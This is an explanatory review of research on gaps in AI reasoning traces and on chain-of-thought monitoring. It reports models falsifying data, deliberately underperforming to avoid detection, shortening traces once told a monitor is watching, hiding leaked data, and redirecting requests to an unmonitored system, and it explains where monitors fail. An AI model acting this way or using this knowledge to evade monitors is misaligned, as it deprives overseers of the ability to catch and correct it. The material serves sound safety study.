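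A commenter noted that short traces may be mislabelled. If the procedure removes each line with 20% probability, a five-line trace has a 33% chance of losing nothing, yet it still counts as a trace with missing steps. If every trace had five lines, Qwen3-8B's 31% would correspond to a detection rate of about 40% on traces that had actually lost a line. A 20-line trace has only about a 1% chance of losing nothing, so the problem matters little if the traces were long, as the commenter also noted.

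The same commenter's more serious objection was that a model that deliberately leaves something out can also make the remaining text read smoothly, which random deletion doesn't do. A better test would use reasoning easy enough for the model to do without writing it down, and give the model an incentive to hide it.

### Why the model's own entropy is a poor detector

The entropy of the model that wrote the trace can't replace the predictor's loss. A model that has already worked out 50 in its hidden states will write "50" with near certainty, so its entropy is low where the text skips a step. A confident guess also produces low entropy. The omitted step has no tokens, so its entropy can't be measured.

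A model's wording can be just as confident when a step is missing. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a PhD student used a diagnostic tool to examine a DeepSeek-R1 trace about which Yankees baseball player had the most walks in 1977. The model had gathered facts but dropped the comparison it needed, and in later steps it treated its tentative conclusion as definite.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence from six models, each made to answer from only some of the sentences in its reasoning traces. Averaged over all compression levels, keeping the highest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones for every model on both AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, although some differences were tiny. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In mathematics, digits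 tend to have low entropy but carry much of the content, so a search for high entropy would miss many places where a missing line matters.

*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) reports a conflicting result. Accuracy didn't fall when a placeholder replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy. The placeholder showed the model where text was missing, whereas the later study joined the remaining sentences without marking the gaps. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study measured entropy at places where a model had skipped a step on its own.

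The later study also shows that hidden states can hold a lot of information that the visible text lacks. On AIME 2025, models given only the number tokens, which made up 10% to 20% of the trace, nearly recovered their original accuracy when those tokens kept their hidden states from the full trace. Those hidden states still contained information from the missing text.

### Illogical shortcuts

Researchers made most of the gaps in these studies by deleting text. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for gaps that models produce themselves. They used 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest. They kept only solutions with the right answer, since a bad step in a wrong solution might be an ordinary mistake.

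Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps. To count as an unfaithful illogical shortcut, a step had to:

- belong to the line of reasoning that led to the answer
- make an obviously invalid deduction, not just a reasonable simplification
- make the answer easier to reach

The trace also had to contain no valid way around the step, no other approach that replaced it, no retraction and no acknowledgement of the fault. The researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

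| Model | Right answers with a shortcut | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 69 | 18.8% | 10.1–29.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 5 of 114 | 4.4% | 0.9–8.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 81 | 3.7% | 0–8.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 172 | 1.2% | 0–2.9% |

Claude's rate clearly drops with thinking, but the DeepSeek models have too few cases to compare. The paper probably swapped the denominators for the two Qwen models. Its rates of 8.7% and 2.4% match 10 of 115 and 1 of 41, but it reports 41 right answers for the first model and 115 for the second. Corrected, the rates would be about 24% and 1%.

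One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which didn't satisfy the equation. It then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only $n = 1$ works. The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination. The model may have recalled the answer or made an easy guess from the pattern.

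Other shortcuts are false statements rather than omissions. In one solution, Claude gave the infinite sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … the value −2. The rates therefore don't measure how often models leave out steps. They also don't count harmless abbreviations, which the questions exclude.

Arcuschin and colleagues sampled 26 new attempts at the problems where Claude, with its thinking mode off, had taken a shortcut. Five of the 17 attempts that contained a shortcut reached the right answer, compared with eight of the nine that didn't. On these problems at least, a shortcut was also a sign that the answer might be wrong.

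### Training models to skip steps

A model can also learn to leave out steps it no longer needs to write. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, taught this to two small models, Llama 2 and phi-3-mini. They first trained each model on full solutions with an instruction to use a given number of steps, adding some shortened examples for the harder cases. They then asked for solutions with one or two fewer steps, kept those that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full solutions and trained again. After five rounds, they trained a final model without instructions about length.

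These are the results for Llama 2. The hard questions are longer than any in the training data.

| Task | Steps | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with unfamiliar symbols | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Adding long numbers | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.2% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Following turns to find a direction | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

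In the addition task, the model learned to add several digits in one step, doing some of the work in its hidden states instead of in the text. These larger steps became more accurate with training. Before this training, the algebra model also left out steps on unfamiliar questions, but those shorter answers were often wrong. A missing step could therefore indicate either failure or skill, depending on the version of the model.

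Deleting steps from training data without checking whether the model can skip them correctly has the opposite effect. *Mind the Gap* removed steps from a set of mathematics solutions and found that training on the worst-affected version lowered accuracy by up to 27.83%. Liu, Guo and colleagues, by contrast, kept only shortened solutions that the model could complete correctly, and always included the full ones.

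Later work applies the idea to reasoning models. *ORION* (2025) trains them on a compact symbolic language that keeps only essential steps. *SKIP* (2026) trains models to stop at suitable points and warns that copying a much terser style from other data can severely reduce accuracy. But shorter traces don't necessarily hide computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried to make a model work on one question while writing sensible reasoning about another, and largely failed.

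### Asking a model to check the steps

Asking a model whether a solution is valid finds few omissions. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 4.7% of solutions with a deleted step and 29.3% of those with an invented fact. The wording of the question partly explains the low detection rates, because an answer can still follow if the reader can infer the missing step.

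Noticing a gap doesn't guarantee an appropriate grade either. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that language models grading university proofs could identify a missing assumption and still give generous marks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its grader was sometimes too lenient in geometry, ignoring a missing step, and sometimes too strict, penalising the omission of a routine one.

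Asking a narrower question produces more false alarms. When Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check its own solutions for clearly illogical steps, it found 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts but also flagged 88 other steps, so about one in six flags was correct.

Training helps models find missing steps, at least when the gaps are artificial. *Mind the Gap* trained a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, on 588,000 solutions, most of them with one to three steps removed. On held-out solutions, 78.0% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 78.4% of all gaps. Both figures were about 34% for a 72-billion-parameter model given only instructions and no training for the task. However, the test counts every deletion as a gap, even if a reader could easily fill it.

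### A review procedure

Surprise, step checking and regeneration fail in different ways, so a reviewer can combine them:

1. Choose the target and write down what a trace may leave out. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a useful model. Its human graders took off one point for skipping a step that follows with little work, but failed a proof that called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious.
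2. Have a smaller model read the trace, and mark sentences where its loss is far above its entropy. Set the cutoff on complete traces from the same model and task.
3. Give a step checker the marked sentences and every other step that the answer relies on. Ask whether each one follows from the text before it, and require the checker to name whatever is missing. It should separate false statements from missing justifications, as the grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) does.
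4. For each suspected gap, hide the suspect line and everything after it, and have a capable model continue several times. Then show the line and ask for the steps that lead to it, allowing the answer that none exist.
5. Send a person the gaps that regeneration can't fill, and those where the attempts disagree.

The third step can't rely on surprise alone, because "No smaller number of boxes works" is a predictable sentence. The fourth step starts with the line hidden because a wrong statement can mislead the model checking it. When Madiraju deleted a value late in a chain, a small model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% when a wrong value replaced it.

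*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a strict rule for regenerated steps, which count only if they correctly derive the line after the gap. Its tests include gaps that can't be filled, so a model that always invents a bridge loses marks. For the pencil problem, the procedure should give results like these:

| Line | Surprise | Step checker | Regeneration | Verdict |
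|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 boxes hold 168 pencils" | Possibly high | Follows | One multiplication | Harmless abbreviation |
| "No smaller number of boxes works" (24 children, 12 boxes) | Low | No reason given | A short argument about common factors | Gap in the proof, but the claim is true |
| "No smaller number of boxes works" (20 children, 20 boxes) | Low | No reason given | Finds that 10 boxes work | False claim |

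Regenerating a missing step shows that the step exists but doesn't show that the original model computed it. The result in the second row would be the same whether the model guessed 12 or found the common factor. Tests of whether the answer depended on the chain don't distinguish these cases either, because they change only what the model wrote.

Before relying on the procedure, a reviewer needs to test it on traces with known gaps, including some gaps that people have judged harmless, and on complete traces to measure false alarms. Every trace labelled as cut must be missing at least one step, and random deletion doesn't guarantee this because it can leave a trace intact.

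## Using these measurements to monitor a model

A company that runs an AI agent can have a second program read the agent's reasoning traces and raise an alarm when one looks suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this program a chain-of-thought monitor. After an alarm, the company can block the agent's action, replace it with a safer one or review the case further.

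Reading traces has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour, partly because models sometimes state their plans explicitly. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training environment. But this kind of monitoring works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down what a monitor needs to see. It may have a habit of thinking out loud, which further training could weaken. Or it may be unable to do the task any other way, which is harder to get around. The argument that necessity makes monitoring safer has five premises:

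1. The worst harms take long reasoning. An AI system that secretly copies itself to another computer, for example, has to plan ahead and avoid detection.
2. Long reasoning has to pass through the written text, because one pass through a transformer has a limited number of layers.
3. People can understand the text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words with their normal meanings.
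4. The text contains something that reveals the harm.
5. The monitor recognises it.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail in several ways. Some dangerous actions require little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important work. New architectures could carry out long reasoning in hidden states, and heavy reinforcement learning could make the written reasoning less readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* provides a rubric for checking readability with few resources.

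The weakest premise is probably that the text reveals the harm, because a task can require a model to write out its reasoning without requiring it to write anything incriminating. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read. The plotter can still use the notebook to record train times and the price of eggs.

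If a model can do the harmful task without a chain, the argument no longer applies, and the monitor depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning. The monitor may still catch some misbehaviour, but a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety, since the harmful reasoning could have stayed in the hidden states. Such a trace is also weak evidence when the model doesn't use its chain, because the written reasoning may have had no effect on the action. Incriminating text is a reason to investigate in all these cases.

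Even a chain of thought that the model uses can leave out what decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that 217 relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

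In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should study hidden states by default because the text is only a partial view of the reasoning. Yet Wang agrees that a chain is easiest to monitor when the harmful behaviour needs step-by-step computation. It is still unclear how many harmful behaviours need it.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of the dangerous capabilities that models have without a chain of thought. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on monitoring the model's written reasoning, it has to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

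### What each measurement adds

The measurements covered so far each check a different part of what a monitor assumes:

| Measurement | What it can tell the operator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace score | Which answers are likely to be wrong | Whether a right answer does harm |
| Necessity test | Which tasks the model can't do without its chain | Whether the chain reveals the model's purpose |
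| Dependence test | Whether the result followed what the chain contained | Whether something outside the chain also mattered |
| Search for omitted steps | Where the written argument has a gap | What the model computed there, if anything |

None of these measurements detects bad intent. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a database, and it also copies the customer records to an outside address. The commands are easy for the model to predict, so its next-token entropy is low. The copy succeeds, and if a researcher changed the address in the trace, the records would go to the new one, so the action depends on the written reasoning. The trace scores well on every measure in the table, even though the action is harmful.

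A trace score could make misconduct harder to catch if a company has people review only the least certain traces. An honest agent that hesitates over a file name would be reviewed before a dishonest agent whose trace shows less uncertainty. Correctness scores and misconduct alarms should therefore go into separate review queues.

Necessity tests are most useful before deployment. The company can measure how often the model succeeds at each harmful task it worries about when the model can't write out its reasoning. If the model often succeeds, a clean trace is only weak evidence of safety on that task, and the company needs other safeguards. Dependence tests are better suited to a sample of traces after deployment, because they require rerunning the model from edited text.

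### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 traces, of which 1% contain misbehaviour. It detects 80% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No misbehaviour | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, or 14%. With $b$ for the share of traces that contain misbehaviour, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

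$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

An example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much $b$ can vary. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave two OpenAI models a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. If the monitor above checked both, about 90% of its alarms would be real for Sol and about 2.7% for Astra. (Apollo warns that Astra often recognised that it was in a test, so the low rate says little about its behaviour elsewhere.)

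If 1% of traces are affected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. At Astra's rate, it would have to fall to 0.14%. Confirming a rate that low takes a lot of data, since 1,000 harmless traces would produce only one or two false alarms.

Sending every alarm to a second monitor with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 14% to 72%, but the pair would detect only 64% of the misbehaviour. These figures assume that the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both read the same text. A high false-alarm rate can still be acceptable when handling an alarm takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues give the example of having the model produce another response instead.

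### Probes and text monitors on new data

A monitor can also use hidden states, where a probe might detect something that the text omits. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared text monitoring with probing in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They built nine tasks, nearly all using traces from Qwen3-32B. They tested GPT-5.2 as the text monitor, with or without labelled examples, against three kinds of probe and a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The probes and the classifier were trained on labelled traces.

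For most tasks they report the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the method correctly does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.25. The monitor in the example above would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, which would be among the better results in this comparison, even though only 14% of its alarms were real.

Probes or word frequencies beat the best text monitor on six of the nine tasks. The biggest differences were in predicting whether the model was about to stop reasoning. After training on other kinds of questions, every probe still had an AUROC above 0.90. The text monitors did worse than chance because they predicted a stop at least 93% of the time, when the model was about to stop in only half the cases. Ivanova and colleagues tried only one monitor model and several prompts, so a better text monitor may be possible.

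The task closest to real monitoring was to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. The prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which was always the correct one. In earlier versions with wrong hints, text monitors did very well, often just by checking whether the answer was right. With correct hints, that shortcut was gone:

| Method | Familiar kind of question | New kind of question |
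|---|---|---|
| Text monitor without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Probes were not always accurate on new data. In a test of detecting whether a user's stated opinion had swayed the model, a linear probe scored 0.809 on moral dilemmas and the best text monitor scored 0.825, but both fell to about chance on questions about sarcasm. This was partly because Ivanova and colleagues had set the alarm threshold on the dilemmas and did not adjust it for the sarcasm questions.

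The entropy of the answer, measured by interrupting the trace after each sentence, identified answers swayed by this kind of influence with an AUROC of 0.83. Ivanova and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the task, because a model that is unsure may be easier to sway. High entropy would be a reason for a monitor to check for influence, but it wouldn't prove that there was any.

On familiar questions, the best probe estimated that entropy from the trace so far well enough to explain 42% of its variation, but on new datasets all the methods typically did worse than always guessing the average. Average entropy ranged from about 0.03 on one dataset to 0.45 on another, so the methods may have detected real differences but estimated them on the wrong scale. Correctness scores have the same calibration problem.

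These results favour using both a text monitor and a probe. The monitor can look for misbehaviour that nobody has collected examples of, and the probe can add information about a specific behaviour with labelled examples. Both need a new threshold when the questions change. None of the tasks gave the model a reason to hide anything, so they don't show how the methods compare when a model is trying to.

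### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on September 3, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI tested three monitors: one that reads only the trace, one that reads only actions and outputs, and one that reads everything. On tasks where nobody asked the model to hide anything, the trace-only monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths.

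Most of the difference came from shorter traces, including empty or nearly empty ones. It mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, so comparisons here need to control for length, as they do for uncertainty scores. A gap remained in two sets of tasks, where Astra gave what looked like an independent justification for its answer, making it hard to detect what had really influenced the answer.

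The monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra, but this isn't always a good sign. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also instructed the models to misbehave and varied what it told them about the monitor. In one test, it told Astra to attack a decoy server. The trace-only monitor caught every successful attack until OpenAI added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much shorter traces, and some successful attacks had no trace. The monitor that had access to everything still caught every successful attack.

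Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that checked the traces for signs of deliberate underperformance caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which sees everything, caught almost none from either model. A model can pick a wrong option without writing any reasoning, so monitoring can't rely on the model needing to write its reasoning down. A trace score might not help either, since a model could choose the wrong option confidently.

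The best evidence for the necessity argument comes from a test with math problems that Astra needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI told the model to solve one secretly while doing a programming job and to hide the result in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but the monitor with full access always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't yet use unrelated text to hide reasoning it depends on, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

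The test does not fully support the second conclusion, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job. Reasoning that serves both a legitimate and a harmful purpose would be much harder to recognise. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra redirected a model's requests to an unmonitored system while describing the change as a permitted test. A monitor with full access failed to detect this, although Astra had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage.

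Another problem, raised in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, is that part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from reading Astra's traces. If those traces reveal less, that evidence is weaker, though results based on Astra's actions are less affected.

### What models can do without writing

Which problems require a chain depends on the model, and this can change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the human working time for problems a model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. According to OpenAI, the gains without a chain include tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its working into the answer.

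AISI warns that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have produced a horizon of five to nine minutes, so contamination or some other change would have to explain the rest. If even part of the increase is real, a developer can't reuse one model's list of tasks that require written reasoning for the next model. For example, a competition problem that takes a person ten minutes would have been beyond Sol's horizon but well within Astra's.

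Astra also controls its traces better than Sol. OpenAI gave the models instructions for writing their traces, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, Astra had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so the answer clearly didn't come from the written text.

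The cause of the extra control is disputed. OpenAI found that it correlates with the ability to work without a chain. The company is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what the traces contained, and doubts that the architecture is responsible. But Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through some layers repeatedly before writing a token. This allows more sequential steps without any text, which weakens the premise that long reasoning has to be written down.

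The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and he called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

### What outsiders can't measure

Most of the methods described so far require access that a company may not give its customers or outside researchers. What they can do depends on what they receive:

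| Access | Possible | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Comparing several answers, asking for confidence, changing the prompt | Reading or testing the trace |
| A summary of the trace | Having a monitor read the summary | Knowing what the summary left out |
| The full trace | Text monitoring, searching for gaps, running a second model over the text | Entropy, perplexity and other scores from the model's own probabilities |
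| Full next-token distributions as well | Most trace scores, including selection of uncertain positions | Probes and patching, which need hidden states |

Editing a step also requires making the model continue from the changed text, and a company can withhold that ability even if it shows the trace. A necessity test requires a way to prevent the model from reasoning. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't easily repeat AISI's measurement.

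These limits matter for detecting unused or incomplete chains of reasoning. Barez and colleagues point out that an outsider can change a hint or reorder the options to see whether something the reasoning doesn't mention affects the answer. Reading a full trace can reveal an error that the model later corrected without comment. But if the model took a shortcut in its hidden states and wrote a coherent explanation, only access to those states can expose the shortcut.

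Even official evaluators had incomplete access to the models' reasoning. Apollo could read Astra's traces for two of its three days of testing but couldn't read Sol's, so it compared how often Astra and an older model, GPT-5.5, mentioned being in a test. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, which would undermine any monitor that relies on those summaries.

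Publishing every trace would solve some of these problems, but Korbak and colleagues warn that companies might then train their models to write harmless-looking traces to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment, which would make the traces less useful for monitoring. They don't recommend for or against publishing. Giving full traces to independent evaluators under confidentiality would avoid much of the pressure to make traces look harmless, but ordinary customers would see only the answers and whatever summaries the company provides.
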